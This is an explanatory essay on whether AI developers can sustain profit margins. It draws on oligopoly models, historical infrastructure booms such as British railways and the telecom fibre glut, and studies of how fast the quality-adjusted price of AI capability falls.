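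The result depends on both firms limiting how much capacity they build. If both had expected more demand and built 7 trillion each, they would have created a small-scale version of the capital cycle's glut. They would keep changing their prices between about $2.90 and $4.50, and each would take in an average of about $20 million a day from capacity that costs $28 million. Like a developer tied to a long rental contract, they would sometimes sell below cost rather than leave more capacity idle.

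Boccard and Wauthy (2000), in *Bertrand competition and Cournot outcomes*, extended the model to more than two firms. In the example, three firms would bring the price down to $7 and ten to about $5.10. They also let firms exceed their capacity at an extra cost. Cournot's result still holds if that cost is above Cournot's price, but if exceeding capacity costs nothing extra, the limit has no effect. A developer that can rent more chips at short notice is therefore closer to Bertrand's model than one that must wait a long time for them. Kreps and Scheinkman thought it "witless to argue in the abstract" about which model was right, since the answer depends on the details of the market.

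Nishball and colleagues argue that market conditions favour the developers. No developer has enough computing capacity to serve the entire market, so none can take all of another's customers by undercutting. They say Anthropic was already turning away some demand by reserving Claude Code for subscribers paying at least $100 a month. They also think the best models are worth far more to buyers than they cost. Their example is SemiAnalysis itself, an unusually enthusiastic customer that was spending on Claude at a rate of up to $10.95 million a year. They say it would pay 30 times the standard Opus price for a fast version of Mythos, a stronger Anthropic model.

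A shortage of computing power doesn't necessarily enrich developers, because the suppliers of scarce hardware can raise their prices too. Nishball and colleagues report that the chip maker Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC had barely raised theirs by May 2026, and they call TSMC's restraint a strategic error. In the two-firm example, if the cost of capacity rose from $4 to $8, the developers' price would rise only to about $10.70 and their margin would halve to 25 percent.

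Narayanan and Kapur reply that the shortage is temporary, and some of SemiAnalysis's own measurements support them. Software improvements alone raised the output of a single Nvidia B300 chip from about 1,000 tokens a second to about 14,000, so better software can relieve a shortage before anyone finishes a new data centre. Nishball and colleagues still expect demand to exceed supply for the foreseeable future, and cheaper tokens may encourage more use. Kreps and Scheinkman's model doesn't predict how long a shortage will last, but it does suggest that developers need to keep building cautiously after it ends, which is hard to reconcile with an investment race.

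### When developers compete by spending on quality

Developers differ in quality partly because they spend money to set themselves apart, and this spending affects how many of them can survive. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton studied costs that a firm can't recover if it leaves the market. Technology determines some of these costs, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory. Others are endogenous, meaning that firms choose how much to spend, as they do on advertising and research.

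Suppose an industry earns $9 billion a year before development costs, and each firm must spend $3 billion a year on development to compete. Three firms can break even. If the industry's earnings grow to $90 billion and the development cost per firm stays the same, 30 firms can break even.

Suppose that firms choose how much to spend on quality, and that a firm spending 10 percent more than a rival wins about 15 percent more business. When industry revenue is $9 billion, three firms each spend $3 billion and break even. When revenue rises to $90 billion, the same three firms put all of the increase into competing on quality, spending $30 billion each, and still break even. A fourth firm has no room to enter, because each of the four would then spend about $25 billion to collect $22.5 billion.

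Real markets are less extreme, but they show a similar pattern. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, found that in markets where firms choose their sunk costs, the minimum level of concentration was higher and fell more slowly as the market grew. In British manufacturing, George Symeonidis found that bigger markets tended to be less concentrated, except in industries that spent heavily on advertising or research. He also found that tougher price competition made industries more concentrated, presumably because thin margins support fewer firms.

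According to Zhang and colleagues, only three developers each earned more than 5 percent of paid revenue on OpenRouter by spring 2026. Sutton's theory suggests this could be because few companies can afford to stay at the frontier, so it isn't proof of pricing power. *Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) describes fierce competition among the leading developers alongside economies of scale that may concentrate the market further. Fierce competition and high concentration are compatible in Sutton's theory.

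Spending that leaves investors with little can still be good for society. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developers invest too little, whereas the BIS model implied that they invest too much. When a developer improves its model, it takes some profit from rivals but also gives customers benefits that it doesn't charge for. Zhang and colleagues put the profit taken from rivals at about 74 cents for every dollar of those benefits. They hold rivals' strategies fixed in this comparison, while the BIS model focuses on the race between developers.

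### Could one developer pull far ahead?

In Sutton's model, firms stay roughly level because each can match what the others spend. A developer that automated AI research might pull ahead of its rivals. Its models would help build better models, and the money those earned would pay for more computing to do further research. This feedback loop is known as recursive self-improvement.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes how expensive computing could strengthen such a lead in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* (2026). If developers had automated software engineering by 2028 and computing cost 15 times as much as in mid-2026, a company without revenue would struggle to outbid the leaders for chips. Expensive computing would also let the developer of the best model charge a higher margin, an example of the Alchian–Allen effect. Suppose two models each use $1 of computing on a task, and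 the developer of the better one adds a $1 markup. The better model costs $2, twice as much as the other. If the computing for the task rises to $10, the prices are $11 and $10, so the better model costs only 10 percent more and its developer has room to charge a larger premium.

In *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis expected Anthropic to follow a version of this strategy, using its margins to pay for models that extend its lead over both closed and open competitors. The margin formula shows how much Anthropic or another developer could gain if it succeeded. With λ = 3 and ε = 1.5, a developer with 30 percent of the market would earn the most profit at a margin of 28 percent, and one with 90 percent of the market would do so at a margin of 56 percent.

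Zhang and colleagues found that after a release put one developer ahead of the other leading companies, its lead shrank at a rate that would remove about 40 to 50 percent of it in a year. For its lead to grow, a developer would have to extend it faster than rivals erode it. Suppose the erosion rate is 0.6 a year. If automated research extended the lead at a rate of 0.4, the lead would still shrink, though more slowly. At a rate of 1, it would grow by about half every year. However, the estimate uses data from 2024 to 2026, and the erosion rate might be very different once AI does most of the research.

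Narayanan and Kapur call a sudden leap by one developer highly implausible and expect the frontier to stay competitive. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, writing in the newsletter Interconnects in June 2026, thought that progress would remain fast across the industry and that claims of an unassailable lead from self-improvement were "overblown". Rivals can automate their own research too. Even a clear leader would need enough computing power to serve its rivals' customers, and serving them would leave fewer chips for research. These are good reasons to doubt that a lead will last, but they are weaker if one developer automates research much earlier than its rivals. That possibility is hard to rule out, and it is the only case considered here in which a single company could avoid price competition almost entirely.

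### A premium tier above a cheap one

Lambert instead expects the market to split between a few closed developers, selling the best models at high margins for demanding work, and many companies selling open models at commodity prices for everything else. Lambert thinks coding agents are the first large market in which customers will keep paying much more for better intelligence, and would personally pay $2,000 a month for the tools of mid-2026. Closed developers can also design their models, surrounding software and serving hardware to work together, whereas open models have to run on many companies' systems.

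The premium depends on the gap between the two tiers. Suppose an open model costs $1 per million tokens and a better closed model costs its developer $4 to serve. A software company that gets $50 more value from the closed model would pay up to $51 for it. A retailer sorting customer emails gets only $2 more and would pay up to $3, so the closed model's developer can't serve it at a profit. If the open model improves until the software company gets only $10 more value from the closed one, it will pay at most $11, even though the closed model works as well as before.

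Zhang and colleagues found such a difference between uses. In data from April 2024 to May 2025, a capability gain of one standard deviation multiplied a model's share by about 20 in programming but by less than 2 in trivia. A premium tier is therefore plausible in programming, though buyers this sensitive to quality may also leave quickly for another premium model. Lambert expects the top tier to be an oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers. Their margins would still depend on how hard they compete with each other.

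Lambert also predicts that frontier developers will let their API businesses decline. They would release their best models through the API later, to save scarce computing power for more profitable products and to make distillation harder. Distillation means training a cheaper model on a better model's output. Narayanan and Kapur agree that the profit is in finished products, but they don't predict that API sales will decline.

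A premium tier can have excellent margins and still be too small to cover the cost of training its models. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) projects that the cost of a frontier training run will rise from about $1.5 billion in 2026 to $18 billion by 2030, or $38 billion if hardware is scarce. It projects that the cost of building a "good enough" model on top of an open one will fall towards $5 million over the same period. A developer that keeps $6 from every million tokens would need to sell 3,000 trillion tokens to recover an $18 billion training run. In this scenario, the premium tier would have to keep growing to cover training costs even if its customers never objected to the price.

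| Model of competition | What could hold prices above marginal cost | What must happen for margins to last |
|---|---|---|
| Identical products (Bertrand) | Nothing, unless one of the conditions fails | Buyers keep paying more for models that perform alike, or one developer keeps a large cost advantage |
| Differentiated products | Buyers prefer particular models | Developers keep most of their customers when they charge more than close rivals, release after release |
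| Limited capacity | No developer can serve the whole market | Capacity stays tight or developers build cautiously, and chip suppliers don't take the gains |
| Spending on quality (Sutton) | High development costs keep the number of rivals small | Gross profit grows faster than the cost of staying at the frontier |
| Runaway leader | Rivals can't match the best model | One developer's lead widens over several rounds of releases, and it has the computing to serve the customers it wins |
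| Two tiers (Lambert) | Demanding customers gain much more from the best models | The gap to open models stays valuable, premium sellers don't undercut each other, and enough customers pay to cover training |

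## Past investment booms and who profited from them

Narayanan and Kapur compared AI with six industries that had to build expensive infrastructure before they could sell much: railways, electricity, telecoms, airlines, cloud computing and chip manufacturing. They think AI resembles these industries because it needs huge amounts of capital, costs little to supply once the capacity exists, and is something other companies turn into more valuable products. Railways, electricity companies, telecoms and airlines ended up with thin margins, and most of the gains went to their customers. Cloud computing and the chip manufacturer TSMC kept high margins.

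### British railways in the 1840s

Britain's early railways were good businesses. *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain* (Campbell and Turner, 2015) reports that passengers on 72 percent of routes had no alternative line in 1843. Between 1842 and 1846, the ten largest companies' receipts rose 42 percent, while their track grew only 25 percent. Dividends climbed from 4.7 percent of the shares' face value in 1843 to 7 percent in 1847.

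In the autumn of 1845, promoters were preparing an estimated 1,263 new railways. They typically told investors that a mile of track would cost £20,000 and bring in £2,000 a year, according to *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012). The new lines cost about £30,000 to £40,000 a mile and brought in £1,000 to £1,500 a year. Annual revenue, before running expenses, was therefore 2.5 to 5 percent of the cost, rather than the 10 percent investors had expected.

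Over the whole expansion, the network's length grew 205 percent and passenger numbers 180 percent, but passenger receipts grew only 109 percent. The average passenger was therefore paying about a quarter less, partly because of competition. By 1850 only 32 percent of the established companies' routes had no alternative, although some of the alternatives belonged to the same company. The share of routes with no alternative run by another company fell from 85 to 66 percent. Dividends dropped to 2.7 percent by the end of 1850, and share prices fell by about two-thirds from their peak.

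Campbell and Turner doubt that the managers could have done better. They estimated that the established companies would have faced even more competition if they had not expanded and rivals had built the same lines. Companies with larger networks also earned higher returns on capital in 1850, though this result covers only 17 companies. Expansion was probably each company's best response to its rivals, even though it hurt them as a group. An AI developer could likewise do better than its more cautious rivals and still earn a poor return.

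Returns to British railway companies stayed low for decades. *How Good Was The Profitability Of British Railways, 1870-1912* (Mitchell, Chambers and Crafts, 2009) found that the return on capital of 15 major companies fell from 5.1 percent in 1872 to 4.3 percent in 1893, and was generally below the cost of capital after the mid-1870s. The return to the country was much higher. The paper cites an estimate of 15 to 20 percent a year for railway investment between 1830 and 1870, including the benefits to passengers and shippers.

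### The fibre boom

The American telecoms boom began in 1997 and turned to bust in 2000. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) traces it to new technology and changes in regulation, which made demand very hard to forecast. Telecoms companies justified their spending by claiming that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Odlyzko and a colleague at AT&T Labs calculated at the time that it was doubling only once a year, as Chancellor recounts in his part of *Valuing AI* (Grantham, 2026), an essay published by the fund manager GMO.

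Companies laid more than $90 billion of fibre in four years, and the bank Merrill Lynch estimated that only 2.6 percent of it was in use, according to InternetNews in *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?* Carrying more data on an existing cable costs very little, so sellers with spare capacity had reason to accept almost any price. Many had planned for prices to fall by 10 percent or more a year, but wholesale prices fell 99 percent in the two or three years after they built their networks, according to Beckert in *Bandwidth price collapse*. Traffic that doubles every year grows eightfold in three years, but at a hundredth of the old price it would bring in only 8 percent of the old revenue.

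Narayanan and Kapur say that telecoms capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, which is hard to reconcile with the amount of cable. *Growth in the "New Economy"* puts the growth of American fibre at 18 to 25 percent a year during the 1990s, or at most about fivefold in seven years. Better equipment at the ends of each fibre would have to explain the remaining increase of almost 40,000-fold. The 186,000-fold figure probably describes what the fibre could have carried with the best equipment, rather than the capacity companies had installed.

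Construction may also have contributed less to the glut than people usually assume. *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* separated the routes each company owned from those it shared through swaps and leases, and found excessive entry only in the shared routes. Sharing let several companies sell capacity along the same physical route, much as many hosts now sell access to the same open-weight model.

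Narayanan and Kapur estimate that telecoms companies lost roughly $2 trillion in market value. WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, and stronger companies bought the networks of failed ones. Internet businesses that used the cheap bandwidth gained the most.

### Cloud computing and TSMC

Cloud companies also rent out fairly standard machines, but they have made it expensive to leave. They charge customers to move data out, offer discounts in return for commitments to spend a set amount, and sell databases and other tools that are hard to replace elsewhere. Suppose a customer plans three years ahead and would have to spend $3 million to move. Its supplier can charge up to $1 million a year more than a rival before the customer gains by leaving. If the same customer only buys tokens through an API and could test a replacement model for $30,000, the supplier can charge only up to $10,000 a year more.

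Developers already use long contracts and prepaid credits, but they usually don't control the customer's data, which sits in established business systems such as Salesforce and SAP. They hope that agents that learn how an organisation works will make up for this. Anthropic's Claude Tag, launched in June 2026, is an early attempt at such an agent. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2026) also predicts that companies will compete mainly over business applications, where integration makes switching harder.

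AI developers have one advantage that cloud companies lacked. Netflix ran its own software on Amazon's servers, whereas a product built on a language model relies on the developer's model for much of its reasoning. Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs Princeton's technology policy clinic, argues in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that this dependence lets developers take a larger share of the value. But it gives them little leverage if another model can do the same reasoning.

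Narayanan and Kapur think cloud companies succeeded by becoming more like sellers of business software, which have kept gross margins of 75 percent or more for decades. Software costs almost nothing to copy, is hard to replace and stays useful for years. An AI model uses computing power for every answer and soon goes out of date, so the easiest way for a developer to gain one of these advantages is by making its product hard to replace. IBM had earlier moved successfully from hardware into more profitable services, but telecoms companies tried for years to sell more profitable products than bandwidth and failed.

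TSMC manufactures chips that other companies design, and it has a near-monopoly on the most advanced ones. Like TSMC, frontier developers need ever larger investment, which keeps out most newcomers. But no developer has a near-monopoly on frontier models, because new training methods spread quickly between developers. Competitors can also download an open model that is nearly as good, whereas a chip factory has to be built. Even a near-monopoly doesn't always charge as much as it could, and TSMC didn't during the chip shortage. Narayanan and Kapur's essay gives no margins for TSMC or the cloud companies, so these cases illustrate ways to escape commoditisation but not how profitable they are.

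### Open-source software

Unlike railway and fibre companies, software companies had to compete with free versions of their product. Taboga uses the software industry's experience to argue that open-weight models will move profits around the AI industry without eliminating them. Open-source software, whose code anyone may use and modify, spread from the early 1990s. Three decades later, both open-source and proprietary software are profitable, although established sellers had feared that open-source software would wipe out their profits.

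Open-source and closed software often served different customers. Companies with skilled engineers wanted code they could inspect and change, while others preferred to pay for a finished system and someone to call when it failed. Sellers of closed software also moved into services such as security, consulting and managed databases. Some made money from the free software itself. Microsoft began supporting Linux, an open-source operating system, on its cloud, and Oracle bought the developer of MySQL, a free rival to its own database.

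Free components also enlarged the market. Suppose 1,000 customers each pay $100 for a system, of which $40 goes to a software company and $60 to the company that hosts it. If free software cuts the price to $60 and the number of customers doubles, the host's revenue rises from $60,000 to $120,000. Total spending rises from $100,000 to $120,000, but the software company's revenue falls from $40,000 to zero.

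Taboga makes two qualifications. First, volunteers wrote much of the early open-source software, whereas open-weight models come from companies that spend heavily on training, publish the results for strategic reasons, and could stop publishing them. Second, the spread of free software hurt the companies whose main product it replaced, even while the rest of the industry grew.

The second qualification matters most for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no older business to fall back on. The argument about different customers may also be weaker for AI. Taboga points out that few organisations have the chips and specialist staff to run published weights as a service, but independent hosts can do it for them.

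### AI and earlier bubbles

In his part of Grantham's essay, Chancellor compares AI with earlier technology manias, using a list of ten features based on Alasdair Nairn's history *Engines That Move Markets*.

| Feature of a mania | Earlier example | AI in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extravagant claims that seem justified | Nikola Tesla predicted in 1904 that wireless would turn the earth into "a huge brain" | Forecasts that AI will cure cancer or double the economy every two to three years |
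| Easy money | The Bank of England cut its lending rate to 2% in the 1840s | Interest rates have risen since 2021 but remain low by historical standards |
| General optimism | An 1830s newspaper called opponents of railways "madmen" | Investors are optimistic, but American consumers are gloomy |
| Promotional publications | New railway papers appeared almost weekly in 1845 | Podcasts, newsletters and social media |
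| A flood of new companies | Hundreds of new railway companies | AI took 60% of US venture capital in 2025, mostly outside public markets |
| Very high valuations | US shares reached 43.5 times long-run average earnings in 2000 | About 40 times |
| Immature technology | Steam and electric cars outsold petrol cars in 1900 | Models still make up facts |
| Too much investment | British railway spending peaked at about 7% of national income | The largest cloud companies spend about 1.3% of US GDP |
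| Fraud and dubious accounting | The railway chairman George Hudson paid dividends out of capital | Few clear cases, but circular deals and longer assumed lives for chips |
| A shakeout | British railway shares fell by more than 65% | It has not happened yet |

Chancellor concludes that AI is a bubble and that most investors will eventually lose heavily. Most of the features he compares with past booms concern investors' mood and share prices, which are weak evidence of whether developers can charge above cost. Over-investment and competition are the features most relevant to pricing power. Chancellor thinks Chinese competitors such as DeepSeek have made it plausible that AI will become a commodity like broadband.

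The list also doesn't reliably distinguish booms that fail from those that succeed. Odlyzko describes Britain's earlier railway mania, in the 1830s, as huge, wildly speculative and corrupt, yet investors came to see it as a success. The list is not much help with timing either. Chancellor suspected in January 2026 that the investment boom was near its end, but Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April was $82 billion, up from $44 billion a year earlier. The models have also improved greatly since he called the technology immature.

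### Did regulation keep profits low?

Kshirsagar objects that regulation and industry structure largely explain why railways, electricity companies and telecoms didn't keep more of the value they created. American railroads charged by weight and distance, so they couldn't take a share of a farm's profits. They also couldn't see which farms were most profitable, and regulators stopped them from expanding into other businesses. AI suppliers face no comparable limits on their prices. They can see how customers use their models, and they sell products that compete with those customers. Kshirsagar expects the large cloud companies to gain most from this, with developers as their junior partners.

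The timing suggests that regulation was not the main cause of the early railway failures. A wave of American railroad bankruptcies followed the financial panic of 1873, but federal regulation began only in 1887 and took nearly two decades to become effective. British railways' return on capital fell for two decades before rules introduced in the mid-1890s froze their freight charges. Poor management was partly to blame for that decline. Mitchell and colleagues estimate that better control of operating costs could have roughly restored returns to their 1870s level in 1897, but would no longer have been enough in 1910.

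Later evidence on how regulation affects profits is mixed. Buck's *Railroad Regulation Reinterpreted* argues that American railroads are profitable today because they were deregulated in the 1970s and 1980s. Airlines were deregulated in the same period, but their margins are still thin. A competitor can buy the same aircraft and start flying a profitable route, whereas few investors would build a second railroad beside the first. In the 1950s and 1960s, American electricity companies built power stations ahead of demand because regulators guaranteed them a rate of profit, according to Phenomenal World (2026).

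Overbuilding and competition explain the crashes better than regulation does. Regulation helps explain why the surviving companies didn't earn more once they had few rivals. A lack of regulation would therefore help AI developers most after the industry had consolidated.

### Choice of cases and the life of the assets

Narayanan and Kapur chose their six cases because they think AI resembles infrastructure, so anyone who thinks it is closer to software will find the cases less persuasive. The results also depend on the dates chosen. British railway shares returned on average 6.7 percent a year after inflation between 1870 and 1897, then almost nothing until the First World War. Six industries are also too few to show how likely developers are to fail.

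The comparison with fibre has further limits. *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) notes that profitable technology companies are paying for much of the AI boom and that computing capacity for inference is scarce, whereas most of the fibre lay unused.

Much of the fibre laid in the 1990s is still in service, so a buyer who paid a tenth of what a bankrupt network cost to build could profit for decades at prices too low for the builder to recover its costs. Kshirsagar puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years, although Meta, Google and Microsoft assume five and a half to six in their accounts. Cheap second-hand chips would therefore hold prices down for much less time than cheap fibre did.

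Open weights, unlike chips, don't wear out, and Kshirsagar suggests that they could be the useful asset an AI bust leaves behind. Hosts could keep selling cheap access to them even if the companies that trained them failed, which would limit what the surviving developers could charge.

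## Posted prices: how fast the price of capability falls

Some estimates of the price of AI show a 30-fold fall in a year, and others show no fall. They differ mainly because newer models are much better than older ones, and economists adjust prices for that improvement in different ways.

### Three ways to measure the trend

A fixed-score index tracks the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given score on a test. A matched-model index averages the price changes of the same model versions over time. A hedonic index uses a regression to estimate how price depends on capability, and sometimes on other features such as speed. It then measures how much the price has changed for a model with the same features.

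Suppose a market has two models in January, and two new ones join them by December.

| Invented model | Test score | January price per million tokens | December price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old large | 50 | $8 | $8 |
| Old small | 40 | $4 | $4 |
| New large | 50 | not yet on sale | $2 |
| New small | 40 | not yet on sale | $1 |

The cheapest model with a score of 50 cost $8 in January and $2 in December, so a fixed-score index falls 75 percent. A matched-model index doesn't fall at all, because both old models cost the same as before. A hedonic index covers every model on sale. In December, the old models, which are half of the total, cost as much for their score as in January, and the new ones cost a quarter as much, so the index, which uses a geometric average, falls 50 percent. If it weights models by sales, and the new ones have three-quarters of sales, it falls 65 percent.

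The 75 percent saving applies to customers who always switch to the best deal, and the zero saving to those who never switch.

### The cheapest way to reach a score

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on five tests had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, or 92 percent a year. The tests cover mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess.

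*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the work, gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question. The cost fell 725-fold, or roughly 80-fold a year, which is far from typical.

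The price falls fastest when a capability is new. Roodman and Bye estimate that it initially falls 66 percent a quarter, slowing to 32 percent a quarter after two years. A question that costs $1 to answer when a model first masters it would cost about 34 cents three months later. One explanation they offer is that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new capability, until competition and better technology bring the price down. If so, frontier developers have pricing power, but they have to keep developing new capabilities to maintain it.

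Prices alone can't show how much of the fall comes from shrinking margins and how much from lower costs. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the two using open-weight models, whose prices should stay close to the cost of serving them. If prices for closed models have fallen faster than prices for open ones, margins on closed models have probably shrunk.

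The study covers April 2024 to November 2025. Gundlach and colleagues calculated each model's cost on a test by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest posted price. They then dropped any model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost.

| Test | Yearly fall, all good-value models | Yearly fall, open-weight models only |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 4.6-fold |
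| AIME (mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 4.7-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 4.7-fold | too few models |

On the science test, prices fell at nearly the same rate among open models as across all models, so lower costs would explain nearly all of the fall. On the mathematics test, prices fell about 2.5 times as fast across all models as among open ones, so profit margins could also have shrunk considerably. But the samples are small, and the margins of error overlap on both tests. The programming estimate is based on only 13 prices and is consistent with no fall.

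Hardware was getting only about 30 percent cheaper a year, so Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the fall in open-model prices, about 3-fold a year, to better algorithms. Here, "better algorithms" includes better training data and more efficient model designs.

Estimates for other periods show even faster declines. The price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024, according to Stanford figures quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. That is about 19-fold a year. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 post by the consultancy CatalystNeuro, put the cost of a given capability at about a thirtieth of its level a year earlier.

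Fixed-score estimates give the lowest price available to a customer who cares only about the test score. A model can match an older one on GPQA Diamond and still be worse at the customer's own work, and few businesses switch every time a cheaper model appears.

### The price of average capability

Hedonic indexes show slower falls. Zhang and colleagues built one from OpenRouter data on 358 model versions between February 2024 and October 2026. Their regression controls for a model's capability, speed, the amount of text it can take in at once, whether it generates reasoning tokens and whether its weights are open. The index, which gives more weight to versions that process more tokens, falls 71 percent a year, or about 3.4-fold.

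In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that the posted price of capability fell by about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with an uncertainty range of 10 to 59 percent. Zhu recovered old prices from archived web pages and estimated each model's capability from its scores on many tests. The resulting price index counts every listing equally, regardless of how many customers it has.

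That probably explains part of the difference between the two results. Zhu had usage figures for 56 models in 2025, and weighting them by tokens raised the estimated fall from about 7-fold to about 21-fold a year. Both estimates are far higher than the one for the full sample, so they indicate only the direction of the effect. Customers tend to use the models whose quality-adjusted prices are falling fastest.

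A hedonic index also depends on how much better the new models are. Suppose a new model costs the same per token as the one it replaces. The price of capability has halved if each token is worth twice as much, but has fallen only 17 percent if each token is worth 20 percent more.

Test scores are an uncertain guide to capability because developers may have trained their models on the test questions. Zhu found signs of this contamination in six of the nine main tests that could be checked. Removing the six left the ranking of models almost unchanged but reduced the gaps in price between better and worse models. The estimated fall in the price of capability was 40 to 59 percent a year with all the tests included, depending on how Zhu allowed for errors in the scores. It dropped to 29 to 32 percent when the six were removed, and two of those three estimates were statistically consistent with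 no fall.

The preliminary paper *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler adjustment, dividing each leading model's token price by its score on Epoch AI's general capability index. The adjusted price falls 38.5 percent a year across 19 releases from March 2023 to March 2026. This method treats a model that scores 10 percent higher as providing 10 percent more per token. The index was not designed to measure value that way, and a small rise in score can make a model useful for work it could not do before.

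### New models bring the price down

Developers rarely cut a model's price after releasing it. In Zhang and colleagues' data, list prices changed in only 3.5 percent of the weeks that versions were available. Their matched-model index falls 14 percent a year with all versions weighted equally. Weighted by usage, it rises about 11 percent a year, because two popular models became more expensive when their promotional launch prices ended. Zhu's matched-model index falls 7 percent a year.

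Almost all of the fall therefore comes from new models. Half of the total decline in Zhu's hedonic index came in two months, February and September 2025. The new models included DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini in February, and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano in September. Price changes on models already on sale moved the index by no more than about 0.2 percent in either month.

The average posted price in Zhu's sample rose about 7 percent a year, so capability got cheaper only because the models on sale got better. From January to July 2026 the index did not clearly fall, which may reflect a pause between important releases or slower progress.

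| Study | What it compares | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | 2023 to 2026 | Down 92% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a fixed score among good-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | Down 81% (science) and 91% (mathematics) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Hedonic index, weighted by tokens | February 2024 to October 2026 | Down 71% |
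| Zhu | Hedonic index, unweighted | January 2025 to July 2026 | Down 40% |
| Bontadini and colleagues | Token price divided by capability score | March 2023 to March 2026 | Down 38.5% |
| Zhu | Same versions over time, unweighted | January 2025 to July 2026 | Down 7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Same versions over time, weighted by tokens | February 2024 to October 2026 | Up 11% |

The price of capability can fall without reducing what developers earn per token. Suppose a developer sells a model for $10 per million tokens and after a year replaces it with one that is twice as good, at the same price. The price of capability has halved, but the developer still collects $10 per million tokens. However, it had to pay for the new model, and it would have lost customers to rivals if it had kept selling the old one.

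The average price that customers pay is a better guide to developers' revenue per token. On OpenRouter, this fell 17 percent a year as buyers moved to cheaper models. At that rate, a $10 price falls to $8.30 after a year. A developer with a serving cost of $4 would keep its 60 percent gross margin if that cost fell to $3.32, which is much easier than matching a fall of 71 or 92 percent.

### Flagships and cheaper models

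Token prices have fallen most clearly for the cheapest models. Du collected 62 list prices from 2020 to 2026 and grouped the models by input price. Prices halved about every 1.1 years for models below 50 cents per million tokens, and about every 1.55 years for those between 50 cents and $5. Prices for flagships above $5 showed no clear trend.

Du groups models by price, which partly produces this pattern. If a developer launches its next flagship at $4, the model counts as mid-priced, so the flagship figures don't include the price drop. Bontadini and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing models by market position. They estimate that leading models' token prices fell 24.5 percent a year, but their margin of error ranges from a fall of 46 percent to a rise of 6 percent.

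OpenAI has models at both ends of the price range. From 30 July 2026, its flagship GPT-5.6 Sol cost 25 times as much per token as its small model Luna, according to figures in the investor's blog post *There's not enough AI*. OpenAI had just cut Luna's price by 80 percent, an unusually large cut for a model already on sale. It has since released newer models. The table also includes Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 for comparison.

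| Model, mid-2026 | Input per million tokens | Output per million tokens | Request with 10,000 input and 1,000 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | 8 cents |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | 4.5 cents |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 | about a third of a cent |

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, the average of its input and output prices was $45 per million tokens. The same average for Sol is $17.50, a fall of about 24 percent a year, even though Sol is a far better model. The price of OpenAI's flagship has fallen much more slowly than the price of any fixed level of capability.

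High flagship prices may reflect high costs or pricing power. Du argues for pricing power, citing reasoning models. OpenAI's o1 listed at $15 per million input tokens in late 2024, and a few months later DeepSeek launched its own reasoning model, R1, at 55 cents. If reasoning were inherently expensive, Du says, no company could have sold it profitably at that price. But R1 may have been cheaper to run, and DeepSeek may have accepted a low profit to win customers. Bontadini and colleagues regard R1's price as a deliberate market-entry strategy and leave it out of their trend.

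The market has also become less concentrated. Du calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which sums the squares of companies' percentage market shares and is 10,000 for a monopoly. It fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, equivalent to going from about two equal-sized companies to about five. OpenAI's share fell from 65 to 34 percent. More competition should make it harder to charge a premium, although the four largest companies still had 81 percent of the market.

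### Price per token and cost per task

Customers want finished work, and models vary widely in how many tokens they use to produce it. Suppose an older model answers a question with 1,000 tokens at $10 per million, and a newer one reasons for longer and uses 10,000 tokens at $5 per million. The price per token has halved, but the answer now costs 5 cents instead of 1 cent.

At the frontier, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on each test rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as tokens generally got cheaper. They had only five to seven record-setting models for each test, so the rates are rough. Still, a customer who insists on the best model may pay more each year for the same set of questions, even though matching last year's results costs much less.

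The higher bill shows that developers can offer customers a more expensive service. But a model that generates ten times as many tokens also needs much more computing, so a developer's revenue per task can rise quickly without any increase in its margin.

Comparing models by token price can also exaggerate how much a customer would save by switching. On a standard set of tests, for example, using Kimi K3 instead of Sol saved less than their token prices suggest. Token prices don't account for reliability either. If a model costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time, each success costs 20 cents on average. A model that costs 15 cents per attempt and succeeds nine times in ten costs about 17 cents per success, and the customer spends less time finding and correcting failures.

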